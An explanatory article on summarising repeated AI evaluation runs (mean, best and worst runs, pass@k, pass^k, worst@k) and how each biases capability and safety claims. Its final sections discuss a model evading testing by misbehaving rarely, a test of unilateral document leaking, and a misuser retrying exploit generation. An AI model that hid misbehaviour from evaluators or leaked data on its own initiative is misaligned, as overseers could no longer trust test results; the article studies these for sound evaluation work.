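# Reporting the best, mean or worst of several evaluation runs

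## Why repeated evaluation runs give different results

To evaluate an AI model, testers give it some input, let it answer or act, and score the result. Developers use evaluations to compare models, find out whether a new model can do something dangerous, and check that it behaves acceptably before release. A language model rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so running the same test ten times usually gives ten somewhat different scores. Whoever reports the test has to turn those scores into one number, and the average, the best and the worst can support quite different conclusions.

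### Tasks, attempts and suite runs

An evaluation is a set of tasks, each a single problem with fixed inputs and a criterion for success, such as a bug in a program that the model must repair. An attempt is one try by the model at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". A grader scores each attempt. The grader can be code that runs the repaired program's tests, a second language model that checks the work against written criteria, or a person. A suite run is one pass through every task in the evaluation, and it produces one overall score, usually the percentage of tasks solved.

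Many current evaluations test agents, which are models that work in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. The program that supplies the instructions, the tools and the loop is called a scaffold or harness. An agent evaluation therefore tests the model and the scaffold together.

Each task has a per-task rate, the probability that a single attempt at it succeeds. The same agent might have a rate of 90% on one task and 50% on another. Because chance affects whether each attempt succeeds, the overall score varies somewhat between runs even if nothing else changes. If attempts are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks, divided by the square of the number of tasks, where p is the per-task rate. Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to this variance. For 500 tasks that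 all have a rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points.

### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the spread on a large scale. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects, where automated tests decide whether the agent's code change works. The study covered three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds (the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym) and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each of the twelve resulting configurations ran the full set of 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

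The best and worst of each configuration's ten suite runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gap was widest for Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0, which averaged 63.8% but ranged from 60.6% to 66.6%. Most published results on such benchmarks rest on one attempt per task, so a gain of two or three points in those results may be due to chance.

The standard deviations, from 0.7 to 1.8 points, are a more consistent measure of variation between runs than the ranges, because a range widens as runs are added. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, and a hundred draws span about five. The measured values are also consistent with the coin-tossing model. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in R2E-Gym. If it had the same chance of solving every task, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured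 1.5. We would expect a lower value like this if many tasks were almost certain to succeed or fail.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the range of 2.2 to 6.0 points as a universal constant and advises testers to measure their own spread. This seems right, because the strongest models now solve far more of SWE-bench Verified than these three did, and an agent that almost always succeeds has little room to vary. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also reports fundamental design problems in the benchmark. But a task that no correct solution can pass lowers every run's score equally, so such faults distort the level of a score more than its spread. Some testers no longer rely on single attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, for example, uses three attempts at each task.

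### Temperature, and why zero does not mean identical

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. The conversion depends on the temperature, with each token's probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). If there are two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. Its chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. By convention, the software always picks the highest-scoring token at temperature 0, so in theory the same input must always give the same output.

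A model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. There were 80 distinct responses among the 1,000. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

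The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and common software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This change slowed generation (from 26 seconds to 42 in one small trial), and an outside tester who reaches a model through its developer's servers cannot make it.

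Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold tested on SWE-bench. The study's abstract gives standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this was true of only three pairs; the others had 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0. A tester who chooses 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one people use.

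### How small differences grow

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed token can change everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of attempts diverged very early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B made two attempts at temperature 0 to write a small addition to the web framework Django. Both attempts contained the same reasoning for 93 tokens, then one planned to search for a particular class and the other planned to check the source code. In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

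Longer tasks leave more room for results to vary between runs. In one example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, a model repeated the same long task from an identical starting state, and its scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679. The example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how large the gap typically is, but it does show that an average over hundreds of tasks can hide large differences between runs of a single task.

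Repeated runs can differ because the agent works differently each time or because the scoring is noisy. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used a task that comes close to separating these two sources. An agent had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and the researchers scored the program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Scoring error was about 0.0005, and running the same finished program again changed the score by about 0.0002. When the researchers repeated the whole job 52 times for each of six pairings of agent and model, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so nearly all of the variation arose while the agent worked. This standard deviation was also larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages,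 and comparisons based on three runs of each put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

### Users, machines and graders

Some evaluations require the agent to hold a conversation. In τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests, a second language model plays the customer and also samples its words at random. Results also depend on which simulated customer is used. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, while repeated runs with the same customer had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested a GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated customers, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The agent made only one attempt per task with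 each customer, so chance explains part of that 15-point gap, but over 375 tasks the gap is too wide to be chance alone. When a simulated customer strayed from its assigned goal, the agent's pass rate fell by about 51 points on average.

The machines an agent runs on also affect its results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Under strict limits, the system shut down some attempts that briefly used too much memory, while generous limits let the agent use resource-heavy methods that would otherwise have failed. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Repeating an evaluation on one set-up will not reveal these differences, but other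 conditions can change between runs. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but has not measured the effect.

Model graders add variation of their own. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, two model graders each marked the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on the individual criteria, with 94.9% agreement on the main set against 89.7% for Astra, but its changes more often fell on criteria that decided the outcome. A submission passes a stage only if it meets every relevant criterion, so one changed verdict can change the overall grade. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports similar variation when models graded the homework of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1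 at temperature 0 gave 65.2% of the students the same score every time, while GPT-5, which did not allow temperature 0, did so for only 13.0%. The two graders differ in more than temperature, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to temperature.

### What a model can do and what it does

Random variation of a few points is a minor problem for a leaderboard. It matters more in safety testing, where a score can determine whether a model is released to the public, and where testers ask two different questions.

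A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can build a working software exploit, while a safety-behaviour evaluation measures what it does, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon. Researchers usually call the first capability and the second propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensities as what a system tends to do.

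Measuring what a model can do does not establish what it tends to do, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unconnected with safe behaviour under pressure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for assessing both, since the likelihood of harm depends on a system's tendency to use the dangerous capabilities it has. Some developers already report the two separately. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the model's scores on virology questions separately from the results of an honesty test.

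Capability test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. One company's safety framework, examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists further training, better prompts and additional tools among the methods, and ties the effort to the resources real attackers would have. The effect of elicitation can be large. In the SWE-bench study, Devstral-2 solved 34.9% of tasks in R2E-Gym and 63.5% in nano-agent, at the same temperature. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration.

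Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards that accompanies its release. They also compare some results with a release threshold, which they set to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. OpenAI, for example, uses capability measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. An error in a reported result can therefore lead to a wrong decision. Dangerous-capability evaluations tend to understate what a model can do, while safety-behaviour evaluations tend to overstate how dependably it behaves.

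Suppose a tester has ten runs of a suite, like those of Devstral-2, with an average score of 63.8%, a best of 66.6% and a worst of 60.6%. The tester could also count the tasks the model solved at least once in ten attempts, or those it solved every time. Which of these numbers should the tester report, and to support which claim?

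## The mean, at least one success, and success every time

Suppose a model attempts a suite of four tasks three times. In run A it solves tasks 1 and 2, in run B it solves tasks 2 and 3, and in run C it solves tasks 1, 2 and 4.

| Task | Run A | Run B | Run C | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | fail | pass | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail | 1 of 3 |
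| 4 | fail | fail | pass | 1 of 3 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 75% | 7 of 12 |

The model succeeded in 7 of its 12 attempts, so its mean score is 58%. Its worst suite run scored 50% and its best 75%. It solved every task at least once, which gives 100%, but it solved only task 2 in all three runs, which gives 25%. All five percentages correctly summarize the same 12 attempts, but a reader who saw only one could think the model was very good or very poor, depending on which one it was.

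The five numbers come in this order, though some may be equal. Any task the model solves in every run also counts towards its worst run's score, so the share of tasks solved every time cannot exceed that score. The share of tasks solved at least once includes all those solved in the best run, so it is at least as high as the best run's score.

### The best run and the best attempt at each task

A tester who reports the "best of five" could mean the highest-scoring of five runs of the whole suite, or the best of five attempts at each task. The two scores can be very different.

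Within one suite run, lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out, so even the best of several runs is close to the mean. If the scores of suite runs follow a normal distribution, the expected best of two runs is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. The expected worst is equally far below the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, so reporting the best of five runs would typically add 0.8 to 2.1 points to the mean score.

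Taking the best attempt at each task raises the score much more than taking the best suite run, because it keeps the lucky attempts at every task and discards the unlucky ones. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the best of five suite runs should score about 52.6%. But the chance of failing a given task all five times is only 1 in 32, so the model should solve 96.9% of the tasks at least once. With 2,000 such tasks, the best run should score about 51.3%, because scores vary less on a longer suite, while the share solved at least once should stay at 96.9%.

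The best suite run's score is therefore a slightly inflated average. It is not a good guide to how many tasks a model could solve with several tries at each.

### Definitions and origins

Both of the task-by-task measures have standard names. For a task with per-task rate p, if the k attempts are independent:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds;
- pass^k = p^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

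The value for a suite is the average of these probabilities over its tasks. At k = 1 both measures equal the mean, so testers often write the mean as pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the model has any chance of solving, and pass^k falls towards the share that it never fails.

Each attempt must start from the same state. If an agent sees why its program failed and then repairs it, that counts as one longer attempt, and counting it as two would confuse success through persistence with success through luck.

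The measure of at least one success comes from research on systems that write programs. In 2019 Sumith Kulal and colleagues published a system that turned pseudocode into C++. It could try many programs for each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the tests. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made the measure standard in their 2021 paper on Codex, a language model trained on code. They reported that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems when it generated one program per problem, and 70.2% when it generated 100. The higher figure is relevant in practice to a programmer with a good set of tests, who can use them to find a program that works.

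A customer-service agent doesn't get a second chance at a request. Thousands of customers may make similar requests, and the company wants each one handled correctly. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests agents on requests such as returns and flight changes under a company's rules. The best agent in the original tests used GPT-4o and succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

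In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that at least one success in several runs (pass@k) shows whether retries can rescue a task, while success in every run shows whether success is reproducible. They consider the mean central for ordinary users, who want an agent to get things right without having to ask it again. They also note that a high pass@k can hide how expensive retries are when each attempt is long.

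### Estimating both from the same attempts

Nobody knows a model's true success rate on each task, so testers estimate pass@k and pass^k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts at each task and check whether any succeeded, for pass@k, or all did, for pass^k. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because each task gives only a yes or no. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each task, with n larger than k, and used all of them. They generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

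Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. If c of the n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimators are:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In both formulas C(n, k) counts all the groups of k attempts that the tester could have picked. C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures, and C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes. (If there are too few failures or successes to fill a group, the count is zero.)

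Suppose a model succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts at a task, and the tester wants to estimate pass@3 and pass^3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts. Only one of these groups consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.992. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. These results suggest that in three tries the model will almost certainly solve the task at least once, but probably not every time.

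The estimators are unbiased, meaning that they are correct on average, because any fixed group of three attempts is a fair trial of three attempts and averaging over all such groups adds no bias. Putting the observed success rate of 0.7 straight into the definitions would instead give 0.973 for pass@k and 0.343 for pass^k. On average, this shortcut understates pass@k and overstates pass^k, and the error can be large when n is small. For a task with a true success rate of 0.5, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.4%. If a tester makes eight attempts and raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, the result averages 3.2%, because an occasional lucky set of six or seven successes raises the average far more than an unlucky set lowers it.

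Estimators of this kind work only for k up to the number of attempts, so a tester with ten attempts can estimate pass^10 but not pass^100. They also assume that the attempts are independent. If a model's success rate depends on server load and the tester makes all the attempts at a task within the same hour, the attempts will tend to succeed or fail together. This will make pass^k higher and pass@k lower than if the same number of attempts were spread over a month.

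### Scores that are not simply pass or fail

Some evaluations give each attempt a graded score, such as 0.8 for an answer that covers most of what a doctor would want to see. These evaluations can report worst@k, the expected lowest score among k attempts. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how likely a model is to give a very poor answer to a clinical question. OpenAI's HealthBench had used it earlier that year.

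Testers can estimate worst@k in the same way as pass^k, by averaging over every possible group of k attempts. When the n scores at a task are sorted from lowest to highest, the i-th score is the lowest in its group if the other k − 1 members come from the n − i scores after it, so its weight in the average is C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k). For example, four attempts with scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 form six possible pairs. The lower score is 0.2 in three of them and 0.8 in the other three, so worst@2 is 0.5, while the mean is 0.675 and worst@4 is 0.2. If every score is either 0 or 1, the lowest of k scores is 1 only when all k attempts succeed, so worst@k equals pass^k.

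Wang and colleagues had each of six models answer 60 cases from their 2,069-question benchmark ten times per case. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for k between 1 and 3 but only about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their score by k = 10. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, scored highest at every k but still lost about a third. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. All six models are well over a year old.

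A lowest score has a weakness that an average does not share to the same degree. DeepSeek-R1 did the grading in this benchmark, and model graders sometimes mark the same answer differently. If the grader wrongly gives one good answer out of ten a score near zero, the mean for that case falls by about a tenth of the scale, but worst@10 falls almost to zero. Some of the decline at high k may therefore come from the grader. (For the same reason, a grader that occasionally passes bad answers will inflate pass@k.)

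### Why the mean does not determine the others

Readers often see only a mean, and they can infer little from it about the results of repeated attempts. For example, a model could have a mean of 50% on two suites, with a success rate of 0.5 on every task in the first, while in the second it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Every task has rate 0.5 | Half have rate 1, half have rate 0 |
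|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 50% |
| pass^8 | 0.4% | 50% |

With eight attempts at each task, the model will solve nearly every task in the first suite at least once, but almost none of them every time. In the second suite, extra attempts don't change which tasks are solved, because the model either always solves a given task or never does.

Real suites lie between these extremes, so putting a suite's mean into the formulas for a single task is a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population of tasks in which a model has a success rate of 0.2 on three-quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for a mean of 0.35. Using the mean would give 1 − 0.65³ = 73% for pass@3 and 0.35³ = 4% for pass^3. Calculating each kind of task separately and then averaging gives 61% and 13%.

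When tasks differ in difficulty, using the average success rate for every task always makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power shrinks small numbers proportionally much more than large ones. In this example, the tasks with a rate of 0.8 still have a 51% chance of three successes, and they keep pass^3 up even though the other tasks contribute almost nothing. Replacing all the rates with their average removes these dependable tasks, which lowers pass^k. It also removes the hard tasks that keep failing however many times the model tries, which raises pass@k. (This is Jensen's inequality: p^k is a convex function of p, and 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave.) The notation makes the mistake easier to make, because pass^k looks like the mean raised to the power k, which is correct for a single task but not for a suite of tasks that differ in difficulty.

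The mean still limits pass^k and pass@k. If the mean success rate is m, pass^k lies between m^k and m, and pass@k lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. Both equal m when the model either always or never solves each task, and both reach their other limit when every task has the same success rate. For a mean of 69% and k = 8, pass^8 could be between 5% and 69%, and pass@8 between 69% and almost 100%.

A second attempt at each task narrows this down considerably. Since pass^2 is the average of p², it exceeds the square of the mean by exactly the variance of the per-task rates. In Milletarì and Kundu's example pass^2 is 0.19 and the square of the mean is 0.1225, so the variance is 0.0675 and the standard deviation is 0.26. A developer who publishes pass^2 along with the mean has therefore also told readers how unevenly the model's successes are distributed. (Adding pass@2 would tell them nothing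 more, because pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice the mean.)

### The same models under three measures

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports all the relevant figures for eleven recent models. In each of its 45 main tasks, an agent has to complete an audit workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. The companies are invented, and each comes with an average of about 180 files. Every model attempted every task eight times, making 3,960 attempts in all. An attempt passed only if it met every applicable criterion on a list averaging about ten items.

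| Model | Mean | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean, 69%. Because n and k are both 8 here, its other two scores come directly from counting tasks. It passed 20 of the 45 tasks every time, 19 sometimes and 6 never, so it scored 44% for success every time and 87% for at least one success. If its success rate had been 69% on every task, those scores would have been 5% and nearly 100%. Applying the single-task formulas to the mean would therefore have badly underestimated the first score and overestimated the second.

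The workpapers differ greatly in difficulty, which explains most of this. Across all eleven models, about 95% of attempts passed on the workpaper that checks whether the record of journal entries is complete, but only about 4% passed on the one for accounts receivable, the money that customers owe.

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have almost the same mean and the same pass@8, with each passing 26 of the 45 tasks at least once. But GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks in all eight attempts, while Kimi K3 had no task that it passed in all eight. GLM-5.2 passed its other 19 tasks an average of 2.6 times out of eight, and Kimi K3 averaged four out of eight across its 26. If the same 45 workpapers had to be completed again, GLM-5.2 would be a reasonable choice for those seven, subject to a review, but Kimi K3 has no comparable set of tasks.

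Two other comparisons change with the measure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have nearly equal means, but Astra is ahead on pass@8 and Sol is ahead on pass^8. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the lowest mean of the eleven models, but it passed eight tasks every time, as many as Sol, whose mean is much higher. The two-task gap between Astra and Sol on pass^8 could easily be due to chance, but a gap of seven tasks to none is harder to explain that way.

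Testers also have to define success before choosing any of these statistics. Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the individual criteria, but its mean was 69% because missing one criterion failed the whole attempt. Its pass^8, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion in all eight attempts, was 44%. Those 20 workpapers could still contain errors, since Huang and colleagues warn that the criteria cover only a sample of what each workpaper contains.

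The test settings can have as large an effect as the statistic. At medium reasoning effort, the setting used in the table, GPT-6 Astra scores 0.13 for success every time, 0.44 for the mean and 0.76 for at least one success. Its mean score rose from 0.24 at the lowest effort setting to 0.71 at the highest.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Audit workpapers are difficult, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k might close on tasks that a model finds easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tests this with 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions.

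The main score in Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, called family pass^4, is much stricter than an ordinary pass^4. A model gets credit for a family of four versions of a question only if it answers every version correctly in each of four attempts, for a total of sixteen correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The score measures consistency both across repeated attempts at one question and across small changes to the question.

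On single attempts, the top five of the 18 models tested answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which measures at least one success. Twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored at least 98.5%, so this measure hardly separates them. On family pass^4, which measures success every time, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the same twelve models ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score and scored 97.8% on single attempts.

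A score of 92.4% under the sixteen-answer rule is rather good for a model that is right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, it would have had only a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting sixteen right in a row. Its errors must have been concentrated in a few families, as the audit agents' failures were in particular workpapers. According to Kelly and colleagues, 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark came from misperceiving an image.

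These scores presumably understate how reliable AI models are on easy questions in general. DeepMind kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter favors questions that models answer inconsistently, and inconsistency is what the benchmark measures.

Comparisons with people also need to use the same kind of score. Faisal reports that human raters answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. The closer equivalent for Astra is its single-attempt score of 97.8%. Astra's 92.4% is the share of families in which all sixteen answers were correct, and people who are right 90.8% of the time would also make mistakes over sixteen answers.

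### Safe every time and unsafe at least once

So far success has meant something desirable, but the same arithmetic applies whichever outcome the tester counts. In a safety-behaviour evaluation each attempt is either safe or unsafe. Over k attempts, either all of them are safe or at least one is unsafe, so:

probability of at least one unsafe attempt in k = 1 − probability that all k attempts are safe

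Pass@k for unsafe behaviour is 1 minus pass^k for safe behaviour. This is true for a single task and for an average over many tasks, even if the attempts are not independent, as when someone rewords a request after each refusal. When an attacker is trying to cause the unsafe behaviour, its pass@k is usually called the attack success rate at k.

If each of k independent attempts at a task has probability q of being unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe attempt is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A model that responds safely to a request 99% of the time has a 90.4% chance of responding safely ten times in a row, so it has a 9.6% chance of at least one unsafe response. If a tester has made n attempts and found u of them unsafe, the unbiased estimate of this probability for k attempts is 1 − C(n − u, k) / C(n, k), which is the pass@k estimator with unsafe attempts counted in place of successes.

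The warning about suite means also applies here. Suppose a model is safe in 99% of all attempts across a large set of harmful requests. It might have a 1% chance of responding unsafely to each request, or it might always respond unsafely to 1% of the requests and never to the others. If someone makes each request 100 times, the first model will respond unsafely at least once to about 63% of the requests, and the second to only 1% of them. But the second model will fail on the first try for any request in that 1%.

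## Why the usual error runs in opposite directions

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has to show that it cannot do certain dangerous things and that it reliably refrains from others. Rare events can refute either claim. These events count as successes in a dangerous-capability evaluation and as failures in a safety-behaviour evaluation, so a summary that misses them makes the capability score too low and the safety score too high.

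### The claim that a model cannot do something

The argument that capability tests understate danger has four premises:

1. The claim is that the model cannot produce some harmful result, so one real success refutes it.
2. A person who wants to misuse the model can try again after a failure.
3. That person can recognise a success.
4. Failures cost that person little.

If these premises hold, what matters is whether any of the misuser's attempts will succeed, so the tester should report at least pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the misuser can afford. Suppose a model builds a working exploit in 5% of attempts. A tester who reports the mean will report 5%, and one who reports the worst of several attempts will almost certainly report zero. But a misuser who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one working exploit. The first success takes 20 attempts on average, so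 if each attempt costs $5 in computing time, a working exploit costs about $100.

A success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure does not prove that it lacks it, because better tools or further training might have produced a success (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). In their example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one exploit test from 5% to 71%. The test itself can also be at fault. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the usual reason is a broken task.

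In this argument, pass@k is a lower bound because it covers only independent repeats with the model as it stands. A misuser can also learn from each failure and change the prompt or the tools. A misuser with access to the model's weights can also train it further, and Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after training.

Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that testers use pass@k far too often, because some value of k will make anything look good. A twenty-sided die rolls a 20 only 5% of the time, yet its pass@100 is 99.4%. People who need an agent to work will call it junk if they get one good result in ten tries. Brooker accepts pass@k only where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is in the loop. A misuser who runs an automated search for exploits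 comes close to meeting those conditions, so the objection is a good one for products but weaker for this kind of misuse.

### The claim that a model dependably does not do something

The argument that behaviour tests overstate safety has three premises:

1. The claim is that the model dependably avoids some harmful act, so it covers every use of the model and not just typical ones.
2. People will use the model far more often than testers can test it.
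3. A single failure can do serious harm.

If these hold, we need to know whether the model will fail at any point in all that use, and a good result from a few attempts is weak evidence that it won't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, or about 10,000 times in a million uses, and a tester makes 100 attempts per run. A single run will show no misbehaviour 37% of the time. If the tester makes five runs and reports the best, the reported run will show none 90% of the time.

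*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions on its own initiative. One small test checked whether the model would leak documents it came across that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. It leaked nothing in 11 scenarios with ten attempts at each. This is good evidence against a strong tendency to leak, but a model with a 1% chance of leaking in each attempt would still pass all 110 attempts about a third of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their methods are far from ruling out rare instances of something a model can do within a single conversation.

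### One question behind both claims

Both arguments call for estimating the chance of at least one dangerous event in the attempts people will actually make. If the attempts are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as pass@k, where q is the probability that a single attempt produces the event and N is the number of attempts.

For a capability claim, the event is completing the harmful task and N is the number of tries a misuser gets. For a behaviour claim, the event is a lapse and N is the number of times people use the model in a relevant situation. Reporting the single-attempt rate amounts to assuming that N is 1. When N × q is well below 1, the formula gives roughly N × q, so the single-attempt rate understates the danger by a factor of about N.

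The next table shows the direction of the error when all the premises hold. "Success" means completing the harmful task in the middle column and acting safely in the right column.

| Statistic | "The model cannot do this" | "The model dependably does not do this" |
|---|---|---|
| Worst suite run | Capability too low | Safety usually still too high |
| Mean | Capability too low | Safety too high |
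| Best suite run | Capability usually still too low | Safety too high |
| pass@k | About right if k matches the misuser's attempts | Safety far too high |
| pass^k | Capability far too low | About right if k matches the number of uses |

Every error in the table makes the model look safer than it is. The errors run in opposite directions only because testers count the dangerous event as a success in one kind of test and as a failure in the other.

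Even the worst suite run's score is too favourable for a claim about a model's behaviour, because it stays close to the mean. If a model responds safely to each of 500 harmful requests 99% of the time, the worst of five runs will score about 98.5%, but the model has only a 37% chance of responding safely to any given request 100 times in a row.

A model that deliberately caused harm could avoid detection by doing so rarely, because models are used far more often than they are tested. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 attempts, it would have a 1% chance of misbehaving in 1,000 tests, but would almost certainly do so at least once in a million uses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an evaluation of whether models can take a harmless action at a chosen low rate. Earlier Claude models could do this when the prompt contained an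 obvious source of randomness or supplied a method, and Mythos Preview was worse at it. In more realistic conditions, the rate fell to zero for every model tested. This gives some reassurance about deliberate strategies of this kind, but a small test can still miss an ordinary rare fault.

### When a misuser cannot recognise success

Retrying helps a misuser only if they can tell which attempt worked. Someone who gets ten plans from a model and chooses one at random is no more likely to end up with a working plan than someone who gets only one.

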